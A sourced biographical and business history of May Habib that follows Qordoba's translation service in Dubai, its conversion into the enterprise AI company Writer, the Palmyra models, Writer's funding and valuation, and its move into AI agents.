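# May Habib: from Qordoba to Writer

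## Education, finance and the founding of Qordoba

May Habib is the chief executive of Writer, a San Francisco company that sells large language models and AI agents to big businesses. According to Observer's *How Writer CEO May Habib Transforms Language Tech Into Enterprise A.I* (2026), its main products in April 2026 were Writer Agent, a platform for multi-step tasks, and Palmyra, its own family of language models. Habib and the computer scientist Waseem AlShikh founded Writer in 2020 by converting Qordoba, a translation business they had run together, which started in Dubai.

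A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. An AI agent uses other software to carry out tasks with several steps. Qordoba's business was localization, which means adapting software, websites or documents to another language and market. Besides translation, a shopping app may also need different place names, references and tone. Companies like Qordoba pay for their early growth by selling shares to investors in funding rounds, usually named seed, Series A, Series B and so on. A company's valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the share price in a round.

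### Harvard and Wall Street

Habib moved from Lebanon to Canada with her family as a child. She was the only one of them who spoke English and often interpreted for the others, an experience Observer connects with her later interest in language technology. She studied economics and Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations at Harvard, graduating in 2007. She received high honors in economics, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *May Habib*.

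She also helped run the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. In November 2005 the paper appointed 87 undergraduates to its next executive board, and The Harvard Crimson's *Crimson Announces New Leadership* (2005) lists Habib and Daniel J. Hemel as the associate managing editors who would lead the News Board. Founders File's *May Habib* correctly gives her title as associate managing editor, and Arabian Business' *May Habib* (2015) correctly says she headed the news board, though it leaves out Hemel. She was still an associate managing editor a year later, when The Harvard Crimson (2006) reported that a committee had picked her as secretary of the Class of 2007, a lifelong job of keeping track of classmates and writing up their news.

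In Mixergy's *How to make leadership decisions based on gut-feeling*, an interview that dates from after early 2019, Habib said she had wanted to be a professor and had applied to doctoral programmes, but could not afford one. She was a finalist for a Rhodes scholarship, did not get it, and at the last minute took a job at Lehman Brothers in New York. As an analyst there, she worked on stock market listings, large debt sales and takeovers for technology clients. One big client was Verifone, which makes payment terminals. After Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, she worked at Barclays Capital through the financial crisis.

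### Technology investing in Abu Dhabi

In 2009, Habib moved to work for Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, which had been a client of the bank. She told Mixergy that she went because the fund needed somebody, she spoke Arabic and she was the top-ranked analyst in her group.

Habib's job was to buy technology companies and oversee them. She recalled being in charge of wiring the money for one purchase in Singapore, "$4 billion in local currency", which would be less in US dollars if she meant Singapore dollars. Upfront Ventures' *Every Business Needs to Be Global* (2017), a post by a later investor in Qordoba, also gives the figure of $4 billion, but for the whole portfolio that Habib helped to manage. In Arabian Business' *May Habib* (2016), she estimated that the portfolio had since grown to more than $20 billion. A later company profile by Contrary Research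 adds that she focused on semiconductors and researched the chipmaker Nvidia.

Her title at the fund is uncertain. Arabian Business called her mergers and acquisitions director in its 2015 entry and vice-president in its 2016 entry, and Founders File gives both titles. These are all later profiles, and none explains the difference. She may have held the titles one after the other, or both in a single job.

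The date of her departure is easier to establish. Arabian Business and the career timeline in Founders File end the Mubadala job in 2011, whereas Contrary Research ends it in January 2013. Much nearer the time, Habib said in *Breaking New Ground* (Hamid, 2015), a profile for the magazine Global Citizen, that she had quit at 26 and was now 30. Someone who was 30 in late 2015 was 26 between late 2010 and late 2012, so January 2013 is just too late. Hamid also describes a two-year stint at the fund, which again points to 2011. In May 2013, in *Qordoba translated its 5 millionth word* (2013), an interview on the Middle Eastern start-up site Wamda, Habib mentioned heated discussions with her team "over the past two years", and the interview treats her as having already left corporate life. 2011 is the better date, though Habib has confused the matter herself, as the story of her co-founder shows.

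### Meeting Waseem AlShikh

The idea for a company came from Habib's travels. She told Hamid that people in emerging markets were going online fast, mostly by phone, and finding little in their own languages. She called this "information poverty". Arabic was the obvious example. Hamid put its share of online content at under two per cent, although almost five per cent of the world's population speak it natively.

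Habib was not an engineer, so she looked for one. By her account to Mixergy, she asked people she trusted for introductions and subscribed to every feed she could find on start-ups and language software. A referral gave her AlShikh's name. She looked him up on GitHub, where programmers publish their code, liked his side projects in machine learning and language processing, and wrote to him on Twitter without an introduction. They had breakfast about three days later, and she then sent him a non-disclosure agreement. AlShikh was used to strangers offering to be chief executive if he would be chief technology officer, and she needed more than one meeting to persuade him. For a while they met after their day jobs to sketch screens and build prototypes.

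AlShikh brought the technical expertise. He grew up in Syria and taught himself both programming and English, according to Upfront Ventures, and he had led a technical team of more than 100 people at iMENA, where he saw the problem of localization from the engineers' side. According to Contrary Research, he also studied computer science and semantics at Beirut Arab University and twice won first place in Syria's national computing competitions. Habib had experience with deals and with companies trying to enter new countries, and could put some of her own savings into the first development work. AlShikh also helped with sales. Habib described him to Mixergy as a secret weapon in sales because customers loved him and he built what they asked for.

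Sources disagree on when Habib and her co-founder met. Observer gives 2011, Habib said 2012 in the Mixergy interview, and Contrary Research gives 2013, with six months of online contact before they met in person. The 2013 date is the weakest. It puts the meeting in the same year as Contrary's date for the founding of Qordoba, which was in business long before then. Contrary also places the meeting during Habib's job at Mubadala, but by its own dates that job ended in January 2013.

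Choosing between 2011 and 2012 is harder. Habib remembered finding a co-founder before building a first version, and since Qordoba launched in December 2011, that order favours Observer's date of 2011. But the launch press release, carried by Zawya (2011), does not mention AlShikh. It names Habib as the only founder and also lists Darine Sabbagh, who ran community relations, and Mona Diab, a computational linguist at Columbia University who advised on language technology and sat on the board. Habib also remembered that customers of the first version had to find their own translators, whereas the service launched in December 2011 came with 400. So the product she built with AlShikh after work may have been a later one, in which case 2012 could be correct. However, she also told Mixergy that it took her a couple of years from 2012 to leave her job and commit full-time. That would make her a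 part-time chief executive until about 2014, which does not fit what she had told Global Citizen in 2015, so her memory for dates in the Mixergy interview is not reliable enough to settle the matter.

### A translation service in Dubai

Qordoba's founding in 2011 is well documented. The company officially launched on 7 December 2011, and its press release contains the words "Founded in 2011". Nabbout (2011), in *Introducing Qordoba*, reported the launch the same day, and Wamda (2012) wrote the following March that Habib had founded the company "last year". In January 2014, Wamda's *Qordoba announces $1.5 million USD Series A investment* dated the launch to 2012, and Slator (2018), a publication on the language industry, repeated that. The error is small, since the service opened in the last weeks of 2011. Contrary Research's date of 2013 and Founders File's date of March 2015 are larger errors,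 because Qordoba had already translated five million words by April 2013. The 2015 date might be related to the company's move to America, but Founders File does not explain it.

Qordoba combined software with people. According to Wamda's *Qordoba Launches Innovative, Affordable Arabic Translation Platform* (2011), customers opened an account on the website, submitted a text and set a deadline, and could then see who was working on each piece, follow its progress and chat with the translators. One linguist translated the text, and others edited and proofread it in separate steps. Software handled the repetitive parts. Nabbout mentions statistical machine translation, which learns from existing translations which phrases in two languages tend to correspond. Each client also had a glossary, so that a name such as Google always had the same Arabic spelling, even if the translator was in Britain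 and the editor in Damascus. Habib gave that example in The National's *Start-up hopes to help UAE businesses lost in translation*.

Habib told The National that Qordoba charged 10 to 20 US cents a word, while translators in the United Arab Emirates charged 20 to 40 on average. Qordoba delivered in eight to 48 hours, and she said it did not compete on price, though its launch announcement had advertised savings of 30 to 50 per cent. Habib also defended the model on social grounds. She expected freelance work to become a main source of jobs in the Arab world, where millions of young people would have to "look beyond the government for economic security".

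By March 2012 Qordoba had 12 clients and more than 450 translators, and its daily output had grown from 5,000 words to around 40,000, according to Wamda. Qordoba took about sixteen months to translate five million words, an average of about 10,000 a day, so March 2012 was a busy period and not typical. Wamda also had an interest in the company's success. It was a customer at the launch, and its investment arm, Wamda Capital, bought a stake in Qordoba that same March for an undisclosed sum.

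Qordoba's network passed 600 linguists by May 2013, when most of its clients were UAE-based multinationals. By January 2014 its clients included Google, LinkedIn, HSBC and the United Nations. Wamda considered Qordoba a technology company rather than a translation agency in 2013. But at the start of 2014 Habib was still trying to get her largest customers to use the software themselves instead of relying on Qordoba's project managers, and in 2015 the company had 31 permanent staff and about 650 linguists. She later told Mixergy she had concluded that it would be hard to build a very large software business in localization without a large services arm.

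Qordoba's product moved towards software. By 2017 its system took the text out of a customer's app, let product managers and translators edit it in one place, and returned it in every language, so engineers no longer had to handle it. Upfront Ventures noted that some customers had also begun to draft their English text in the system, and this use contributed to the company's change of product in 2018.

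### Investors and the move to San Francisco

Qordoba first raised outside money in an angel round, a sale of shares to wealthy individuals. The investors included current and former partners of Intel Capital, CMEA Capital and Mubadala, as well as Fadi Ghandour, the chief executive of the delivery company Aramex. Habib told Mixergy that her first seed money was about $550,000, probably from this round. A friend who had been advising her offered to invest and set the price, which gave her terms to show other investors. Qordoba then announced three larger rounds.

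| Date | Amount | Name of round | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | $1.5 million | Series A | Silicon Oasis Investments, MENA Venture Investments |
| May 2017 | $5 million | Series A | Upfront Ventures, Rincon Venture Partners |
| October 2018 | $11.5 million | Series B | Aspect Ventures (lead), Upfront, Rincon, Broadway Angels, The Perkins Fund, Michael Stoppelman |

That list includes two Series A rounds. The first came from investors in the Gulf, including a fund that Ghandour had founded, and was meant to pay for product development. The second came from Californian venture capital firms, and Qordoba (2017) announced it as a Series A without mentioning the earlier one. A company can restart its count of rounds, and taking on new investors in a new country is a natural time to do so. Kara Nortman of Upfront and Jim Andelman of Rincon joined the board.

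Habib told Global Citizen in late 2015 that Qordoba had expanded to San Francisco the year before and now had its headquarters there. "We learnt more in a week here than we did in months" before the move, she said. Forbes, which interviewed her in 2018, credited the 2017 investment with helping Qordoba to relocate. The 2015 article is better evidence for the date, and the 2017 investment can at most have completed a move that was already under way.

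Habib's best-known remarks on raising money as an outsider come from the same Forbes interview. She had no permanent visa when she pitched to Californian investors. AlShikh was a Syrian who had taught himself English, and she was a former banker running a company from Dubai. As she told it, the investors were astonished that "this foreign guy with this thick accent" and a woman an ocean away had won Visa, the payments company, as a customer. They then pre-empted the round, offering money before the company had gone out to raise it. In her account, the founders' background made it hard to get a hearing, and winning a famous client overcame that. The detail about the ocean is hard to explain if she meant the 2017 round, because the headquarters had by then been in San Francisco for at least a year and a half. Habib may have been combining several meetings.

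Habib had sounded more relaxed in 2015, when Hamid wrote that she had not found it hard to establish herself as a woman in a male-dominated market. Habib said then that women succeed for the same reasons as anyone else. But this was before the Californian rounds, and her backers were still mostly people she could reach through Mubadala and the Gulf's small start-up scene. By the end of 2018, two of the main investors, Nortman and Jennifer Fonstad of Aspect, were women, as were more than half of the board members.

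Qordoba's three announced rounds total $18 million, but the company put its total at $21 million in October 2018, as reported in MarTech Series' *Qordoba Announces $11.5 Million Series B Funding, Led by Aspect Ventures*. Global Citizen reported that Qordoba had raised $4 million by late 2015, in rounds in 2012 and 2015. Adding the $5 million and $11.5 million rounds gives $20.5 million, which explains most of the difference. About $2.5 million of early money therefore came from outside the three announced rounds, part of it from the angels and Wamda Capital. Contrary Research later put Qordoba's lifetime total at $23 million without a breakdown, and the extra $2 million remains unexplained.

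## How Qordoba became Writer

By October 2018, when it raised its last round, Qordoba had gradually stopped presenting itself as a translation business. In its early years, customers paid it to manage human translators on jobs that, according to Contrary Research, included academic textbooks, legal documents and entire mobile apps. Radical Ventures, which later invested in Writer, says this work also generated training data for Qordoba's own translation models.

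### From translating text to checking it

Qordoba then built software that took text out of an app's code for translation. When the translations were ready, the software sent them to the customer's GitHub account as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that an engineer can review and accept. In the company's funding announcement (Qordoba, 2017), Habib said it was now "dead simple" for engineers to "abstract natural human language from code".

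Because all of a customer's text was in one place, Habib and AlShikh could see how uneven the English was even before translation. In a podcast interview, Unusual Ventures' *Writer's product-market fit journey* (2023), Habib said that customers in sales, support, marketing and documentation all had trouble with the quality of their original text. This was also a problem for localization, since every translator works from the same English sentence.

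By 2018 the main product dealt with this directly. Forbes described a side panel that checked wording for language, grammar and consistency with the customer's style guide, which sets out a company's preferred names, spellings and tone. Forbes paraphrased Habib as comparing the software to a guard rail. It was meant for engineers who would rather be coding and who made mistakes as they kept retyping company names and slogans. She later used the word for limits on AI systems, as in the guardrail framework of 2024.

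As an invented example, suppose a bank's app has a payment feature called QuickPay. Three engineers have written its name in three ways.

| Screen | Text in the app | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Send money with QuickPay | No change |
| Settings | Set your Quick Pay limit | Flag, suggest "QuickPay" |
| Error message | Your Quickpay transfer failed | Flag, suggest "QuickPay" |

A spell-checker would accept "Quick Pay", because both words are correct English. A style checker needs a list of approved terms, and Crozdesk, a software directory, includes a "brand dictionary and terminology bank" among Qordoba's features, along with a Chrome plugin. Simple matching against such a list is enough to catch "Quick Pay". Deciding that "Need to make a quick payment?" is fine, or that the error message is too blunt for a worried customer, is harder because the software has to account for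 meaning and tone.

In the 2018 announcement carried by MarTech Series, Qordoba was already saying that customers could measure the emotion and style of their text, and it planned to spend part of the new money on deep learning models that recognise emotion. Habib said customers could predict whether their wording would work for its audience, which is a much bigger claim than catching a misspelt name. The evidence for demand concerned the simpler problem. Jennifer Fonstad of Aspect Ventures told Forbes that her firm had asked companies in its own portfolio, and all of them had that problem.

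### Transformers and on-brand text

A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern large language models. Google researchers published the design in the June 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* and first tested it on translation. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time and tended to miss connections between words that were far apart. A transformer compares each word in a passage with the others and learns which ones are relevant to each other. In "The card failed because it had expired", for example, a transformer can connect "it" directly to "card". The original design had an encoder, which turns the input into numbers that represent each word in its context, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to produce the output piece by piece.

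Habib and AlShikh reasoned that if software could turn French into English, it could also turn "off-brand" text into "on-brand" text, as Habib explained in Insight Partners' *May Habib is challenging a $13 billion incumbent with WRITER* (2023), a profile by one of Writer's investors. Both tasks should preserve the meaning while changing the wording to follow a set of conventions, and a company's style guide would take the place of the second language's grammar.

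Rewriting is a lot like translation, but it has less data to learn from. A translation model can learn from millions of sentences that people have translated. Few companies keep thousands of bad sentences next to corrected versions, and a style guide may be only a few pages long. A rewriting tool therefore has to learn most of its English from general text and the company's preferences from a small number of rules and examples.

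Accounts of when the founders had this idea differ by more than two years. Insight Partners connects it to the June 2017 paper and says they thought about it for a few more years before launching Writer. Contrary Research also gives 2017. An undated YesPress profile, *May Habib, Co-founder and CEO of Writer*, says they discovered transformers in late 2019. In First Round Review's *Scaling and selling AI products for enterprise*, Habib said they came across the technology while building translation models at Qordoba, but gave no date. She told Unusual Ventures that they set Writer's product strategy at the end of 2019 and in early 2020. The most likely explanation is that they learned about transformers some time after June 2017 and decided to build a company around them in late 2019, and that YesPress merged the two events.

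Transformers do not fully explain Qordoba's change of product. The company was already selling a checker for English text in October 2018, and its announcement at the time did not mention them. They matter more for the next step, when the product went from pointing out bad sentences to writing better ones.

### The conversion in 2020

Before committing, Habib surveyed people who used the business version of Grammarly, the best-known writing checker, and talked to dozens of companies, she told First Round Review. She spoke early on with Jamie Barnett, a marketing chief who had bought localization from Qordoba. Habib came away thinking of writing as the last business process that companies had not organised.

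Habib also felt that the move was "a betrayal". Qordoba had worked to make other languages more available, while the new product would improve English for companies that already used it. She justified the change by arguing that unequal access to AI would create far more inequality than language differences do. That argument supports making AI widely available, but she went on to sell the product to large companies.

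Qordoba released its new product before it changed its name to Writer. It launched an "AI writing assistant for teams" on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, on 3 March 2020, according to *Qordoba*, a page on the launch tracker hunted.space. Customers could write a style guide in the product, and their staff would then get the same advice on terminology and tone wherever they wrote. Insight Partners dates the launch of Writer to September 2020. Contrary Research says the company was founded in August and converted from Qordoba in September, but doesn't explain the discrepancy.

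Writer gives 2020 as its founding year, and Habib told Unusual Ventures that it was "a completely different company" from Qordoba. Its product worked on English instead of foreign languages, its buyers were different, and it had to learn a new way of selling. It also restarted its funding rounds at seed.

But much of Qordoba carried over. The founders were the same, Aspect and Upfront invested again, and the core idea of converting text from one set of conventions to another came from translation. Product Hunt now keeps *Qordoba*, Messina's post introducing the March 2020 launch, on Writer's own page. Insight Partners, in *How WRITER is building for the era of AI-native enterprise* (2026), wrote that the company "started life as Qordoba". None of these accounts describes the legal step, so it is unclear whether Qordoba's corporation changed its name or a new one took over the business. Commercially,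 Writer is a continuation of Qordoba with a new product. Counting from 2020 makes its early progress look faster than it was. Accenture and Intuit became customers that year, but Habib had already been selling software to large companies for several years.

### Selling AI writing before and after ChatGPT

Writer's first investor presentation had a slide showing the company's planned move from "AI writing assistant" to "AI writing". Habib also used the slide in sales presentations, and it frightened people. She recalled someone, probably an editor at the Mayo Clinic, telling her to "kill that slide". She took it out for customers, but the plan did not change.

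For the time being, Writer competed with Grammarly as a better editor for companies. Its buyers were directors of content marketing or product content. Technical documentation teams were a natural market because they needed strict control over terms, but they were also among the least interested in having software come up with ideas. Habib said Writer won some contracts on security because it analysed text in the browser and did not keep it. Still, the founders had to persuade customers one at a time, and it took until the first quarter of 2021 for more than half of users to use the product daily rather than monthly.

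Better technology did not solve this. For a while, Writer used GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It wrote long passages far better than Writer's own software, but Habib told Unusual Ventures that customers' reaction was "basically the same". In mid-2022, when other start-ups were making a lot of money from individual subscribers, she privately doubted the decision to sell to large companies and prayed that it was right.

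ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made generative AI familiar. Habib told Insight Partners that one customer had refused to try Writer because she distrusted AI, but agreed to a demonstration after her son came home from fourth grade talking about ChatGPT. Trying AI had once seemed risky, but people now looked silly if they had not tried it. Writer's buyers also changed, from the people in charge of a company's wording to IT departments, heads of AI and boards. Some of those executives wanted much more than better copy. One bank's chief operating officer asked if AI could cut a two-week process for taking on new clients to two days.

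ChatGPT also brought competitors. In Madrona's *How Writer CEO May Habib Is Making GenAI Work For the Enterprise*, Habib described a memo that Writer sent to staff and investors around that time. In it, Writer predicted that high-quality consumer AI would be free and that Microsoft would take over the market for personal productivity tools. Writer needed to offer large companies something they could not get from free consumer AI or from Microsoft, and part of its answer was to have its own models.

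### Why Writer trained its own models

Writer began work on its Palmyra models before ChatGPT was released. Weaver (2023) wrote in *Palmyra LLMs empower secure, enterprise-grade generative AI for business*, a March post on Writer's blog, that the company had been developing them for more than a year. The name comes from the ancient city of Palmyra in Syria, the country where AlShikh grew up, and honours the city's queen, Zenobia, who rebelled against Rome.

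Writer launched three Palmyra models on 13 February 2023. Their size is the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training.

| Model | Parameters | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Palmyra Small | 128 million | Free download |
| Palmyra Base | 5 billion | Free download |
| Palmyra Large | 20 billion | Writer's platform and paid API |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so even Palmyra Large was small for its time. Writer advertised the models as trained mainly on business writing and marketing text. Writer's *Palmyra Large 20B* describes a training set of more than 800 billion tokens (words or parts of words), some of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

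Habib wanted Writer to own its models partly for control. She told Madrona that a company cannot guarantee reliability, speed or accuracy if it depends on somebody else's model, and that customers with sensitive data wanted a model small enough to run in their own private cloud. Cost was another reason. insideHPC's *Generative AI Platform Writer Launches 3 Enterprise Models* (2023), which carried the launch announcement, gives the price of Palmyra Large as one US cent per 1,000 tokens, half that of OpenAI's davinci-003. Two years later, in Amazon's *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025), Writer said training its new flagship cost $1 million in GPUs. This figure does not include salaries or data.

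Writer promised never to train its models on customers' data. This is a weaker argument for building a model from scratch, because a company can make the same promise while running someone else's downloadable model on its own servers. Habib's better argument, from Runtime's 2025 interview *Writer's May Habib*, is that banks and health insurers ask what a model was trained on, and only its developer knows.

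People advised Habib not to build models, and they had reasonable arguments. Training is expensive, and models become outdated quickly. Writer, for example, no longer maintains Palmyra Large and tells people not to use it for anything important. A company that builds on other developers' models can switch whenever a better one comes out and spend its money on the software around it. Habib partly agreed. She told First Round Review that customers should use OpenAI's GPT-4 for tasks that needed none of their own data, had nothing to do with medicine or finance, and did not have to run on their own machines.

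### Palmyra in 2026

Palmyra is still Writer's main model family. In a 2025 interview, Masters of Scale's *How Writer is helping Fortune 500 companies become AI-forward*, Habib said that 95 per cent of the work on Writer's platform ran on Palmyra. The share may be lower now, because customers have been able to choose Anthropic and OpenAI models in Writer Agent since August 2026. The default there is Palmyra X6, according to Writer's *Models overview*. The company plans to retire X4 and X5 on 14 December 2026 and move their users to X6.

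In its announcement, Writer said it had built X6 by post-training GLM 5.2, meaning that it took a finished model and trained it further for its own purposes. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) names Z.ai as the developer of GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters.

This clearly departs from Habib's earlier statements. In 2024 she told Madrona that Writer's models were "not fine-tuned open source" and that the company had built them from scratch. In 2025 she objected to open-weight models because Writer could not tell companies like Goldman Sachs or UnitedHealthcare what data the models were trained on. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai has not disclosed the training data for GLM 5.2. Unless Z.ai has told Writer privately, her objection now applies to Writer's flagship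 model.

The arguments from control and privacy are stronger, because Writer can run its copy on its own servers and Z.ai does not need to see any customer's data. Writer charges $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for X6. Those prices are lower than those of the models it compared X6 with, but higher than the $1.40 and $4.40 that Z.ai charges for GLM 5.2. Customers pay extra for Writer's additional training and for a model that fits its agent software. X6 averaged 0.87 out of 1 on Writer's nine tests of business tasks, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.86. Writer's announcement does not include a score for the unmodified GLM 5.2, so readers cannot tell from it how much of that result comes from Writer's own work.

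## Writer's funding, growth and leadership

Habib raised far more money for Writer than she had for Qordoba. Writer sold shares in four rounds between August 2020 and November 2024.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Seed | $5 million | Aspect Ventures | Unknown |
| November 2021 | Series A | $21 million | Insight Partners | Probably under $170 million |
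| September 2023 | Series B | $100 million | ICONIQ Growth | $500 million, or up to $750 million |
| November 2024 | Series C | $200 million | Premji Invest, Radical Ventures, ICONIQ Growth | $1.9 billion |

The four amounts add up to $326 million, the same total as in Writer's *Newsroom*. That total leaves out the $21 million to $23 million that Qordoba raised. With that included, investors have put almost $350 million into the business that Habib and AlShikh built.

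Sources disagree about who led the seed round. Habib (2023) named Aspect Ventures in *WRITER raises $100 million in Series B to deliver on generative AI*, while ZME Science named Upfront Ventures. Both firms had backed Qordoba and invested in the seed round, so they are easy to mix up. Habib is the better source because she was a party to the deal.

By the Series A, Writer had more than 150 customers. It said its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had more than tripled in 12 months. Ryan Hinkle of Insight Partners joined the board. Writer did not publish its valuation for the round, but Startup Scene's *San Francisco-Based AI Startup Writer Raises $100 Million* reported that the Series B valuation of $500 million was more than three times the previous one, which puts the earlier valuation below about $167 million.

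The Series B came almost ten months after the release of ChatGPT. Habib wrote that revenue had grown tenfold in two years. *Writer*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, suggests that most of this growth was recent, with annual recurring revenue rising from $2 million in 2022 to $16 million in 2023. Writer said that two existing customers, Accenture and Vanguard, also invested, and that Doug Pepper of ICONIQ Growth joined the board.

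### The Series C and its investors

Writer (2024) announced the Series C on 12 November 2024. ICONIQ Growth, which had led the previous round, co-led this one with two new leads: Premji Invest, the investment firm of the Indian technology billionaire Azim Premji, and Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that specialises in AI. Sandesh Patnam of Premji Invest and Rob Toews of Radical joined Writer's board.

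The venture capital arms of Adobe, Citi, IBM, Salesforce and Workday invested, as did B Capital. Accenture, Vanguard, Insight Partners and Balderton invested again. Writer planned to spend the money on AI that could plan and carry out complicated work across a company's departments and software. It also promised more ready-made applications and agents for healthcare, retail and finance.

Some of these investors were also customers. Patrick Stokes, a Salesforce executive, said in the announcement that Writer had sped up work at Salesforce and that it was joining "not only as an investor, but also as a customer". Investment from a customer can be a good sign, because the customer has used the product and knows its faults. But owning shares also gives a customer a reason to keep buying, so its contract is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company with no stake. Writer has not disclosed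 how much of its revenue comes from its shareholders.

Salesforce is also a competitor. In 2026, Writer released agents that can start work on their own, which DevX (2026) said put it in direct competition with Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon. Sacra lists this competition as one of Writer's main risks. Employees already work in Salesforce's and Microsoft's programs all day, and if the agents built into those programs are good enough, customers have less reason to pay for Writer's.

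### What the price assumed

The Series C valued Writer at 3.8 times its reported Series B valuation of $500 million, 14 months later. SiliconANGLE's *Enterprise-focused generative AI startup Writer raises $100M* (2023) reported the $500 million figure at the time, citing Bloomberg. A year later, SiliconANGLE's *Writer reels in $200M for its generative AI toolkit* (2024) gave a range of $500 million to $750 million, and the top of that range would lower the multiple to about 2.5. Contrary Research also uses $500 million, which is the better-supported figure.

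Sacra estimates that Writer had $47 million in annual recurring revenue in November 2024. Investors valued the company at $1.9 billion, about 40 times that figure. Writer does not publish its revenue, so the ratio depends heavily on Sacra's estimate. If the true figure was $60 million, the ratio was about 32.

On the same estimates, the Series B price was about 31 times revenue, so investors seem to have paid for Writer's growth and also raised the price per dollar of revenue. The second conclusion is shaky because Sacra does not say which month of 2023 its $16 million refers to, and Writer was growing so fast that its revenue could have been much lower in September than in December.

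A ratio of 40 was high, but other AI companies had similar ones. Contrary Research calculated 39 for OpenAI, 23 for Anthropic, 20 for the marketing-text company Jasper and 54 for Hebbia, which makes AI search tools for businesses. OpenAI's ratio was about the same as Writer's, though its revenue was roughly 85 times as large. The comparison is rough because the valuations come from different dates.

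Investors pay such a price only if they expect revenue to grow several times over. Suppose, for illustration, that growth eventually slows and buyers value Writer at ten times its revenue. Writer would then need $190 million in annual recurring revenue, about four times what it had, just to be worth $1.9 billion again. That would take two years if revenue doubled every year, but almost three and a half years if it grew by 50 per cent a year. For the Series C investors to triple their money, Writer would need about $570 million in annual recurring revenue, and more if it issued new shares in the meantime.

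The optimistic case relied heavily on existing customers. In April 2025, VentureBeat's *Writer unveils AI HQ platform betting on agents to transform enterprise work* reported that Writer had net revenue retention of 160 per cent. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, including any that have left. At that rate, revenue of $47 million would grow to $75 million after a year and about $190 million after three, without new customers.

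That is a lot to expect for three years in a row. The 160 per cent is Writer's own figure, and growth at this rate gets harder once a customer has rolled the product out to most departments. VentureBeat, citing Forbes, wrote that some clients had increased their spending from $200,000 or $300,000 to about $1 million each. Contrary Research pointed out that large companies take a long time to sign contracts and may cut spending in a downturn, and that losing one big customer could noticeably reduce revenue.

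### Funding since November 2024

The Series C is still Writer's latest known round. The Observer profile of April 2026 listed it as the company's last raise, and Writer still puts its total funding at $326 million. Sacra mentions a $1.98 billion valuation reported in June 2025 but gives the same funding total, so the valuation does not indicate a new raise.

The investment firm WndrCo took part in Writer's Series B. The Series C announcement didn't mention the firm, but Writer began including it in its standard list of backers in 2025. Because WndrCo was already an investor, its reappearance doesn't indicate another round.

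The second is harder to rule out. In October 2025, Salesforce named Writer among the "new investments" of its AI fund, and SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce Ventures bets on Writer to power agentic AI’s next wave* (2025) covered the investment that month. Sacra treats it as new but gives no amount. However, Salesforce was reviewing the year since it had expanded the fund, which included the Series C, so the statement most likely refers to the shares it bought in November 2024.

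Writer's latest known valuation is $1.9 billion, from November 2024. Headlines in 2026 still used that figure, but nobody outside the company knows what investors would pay now.

### From writing tools to agents

Habib had planned to sell agents well before the Series C, listing them among Writer's next products in her 2023 Series B post. In June 2024 Writer bought Streamsync, which had an open-source framework for building AI applications, and launched AI Studio, a set of tools that customers could use to build their own.

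AI HQ followed on 10 April 2025. Writer (2025) described three parts: Agent Builder, where business staff and IT departments could design agents together; a library of more than 100 finished agents; and tools that let IT monitor what each agent was doing. Uber, Salesforce, Franklin Templeton and Commvault tested it early. The library was available immediately, and Writer opened the builder and monitoring tools to all customers on 25 June (Writer, 2025).

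At the launch, Habib said that "the vast majority of enterprises have not gotten meaningful results from generative AI." She thought companies had focused too much on wording their prompts and now needed to map out whole processes. Writer demonstrated a marketing agent that read a strategy brief, set up a project in Adobe's planning software, wrote the content, found or made pictures, and prepared everything for legal review. Writer's older product would have helped only with the writing.

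Habib also promoted agents as a way to employ fewer people. "Ten percent of the headcount is going to be enough," she told Forbes. At the launch she was more reassuring, predicting that within five to ten years people would mostly build AI that does the work, and that this would create rewarding new jobs. Both predictions could come true, but if a team needs only a tenth of its staff, the new jobs would have to absorb many people. VentureBeat's report contains no estimate of how many jobs there would be.

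In November 2025, Writer combined its chatbot and a more independent agent, which had been in testing since the summer, into Writer Agent (Writer, 2025). Employees could save a series of steps as a Playbook and share it with colleagues. Routines ran Playbooks on a schedule, and Connectors gave the agent access to programs such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. At the mortgage lender New American Funding, a marketing manager uploaded task descriptions and related notes and files, and the agent updated email campaigns or turned an article into video scripts and captions.

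In 2026 Writer added triggers, which let an event in another program start an agent's work; until then a person had to start or schedule it. For instance, a new customer complaint could prompt an agent to look up the account and draft a reply before anyone had read the complaint.

This makes the product more useful but also makes mistakes more serious. A poor suggestion from a writing assistant does no harm if the employee ignores it. Sacra points out that Writer's agents can read, change and delete material in customers' systems, and that the company's suite for supervising them was still in early access. Administrators can, though, switch off web browsing in Writer Agent and restrict which data and programs it can use.

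### Customers and results

Writer's revenue has grown faster than its number of customers. Contrary Research counted 250 enterprise customers in mid-2024, and *This Founder Bet Against the ChatGPT Hype* (Sheridan, 2026) reported roughly 300 in March 2026, including Qualcomm, Cigna and AstraZeneca. If both counts are about right, the number rose by only a fifth in almost two years. Any fast revenue growth over that period must have come mostly from bigger contracts, which fits Habib's strategy of starting in one department and spreading to others.

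Writer also said in January 2026 that it was supporting nearly one-third of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. That would be about 165 companies, more than half of its customers, which is possible for a business that sells mainly to very large companies. The claim does not show how much each company uses or pays for the product.

Small customers contribute little to Writer's income. In April 2025 the company introduced a Starter plan for up to 20 people at $29 per person a month, billed annually. A full Starter account brings in just under $7,000 a year, while some large companies initially pay $200,000 or more.

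Sacra's latest estimate of Writer's revenue is for November 2024. Writer has since reported record growth in annual recurring revenue outside the United States, but gave no amount. Without a newer figure, outsiders cannot check whether Writer has grown as quickly as its valuation required.

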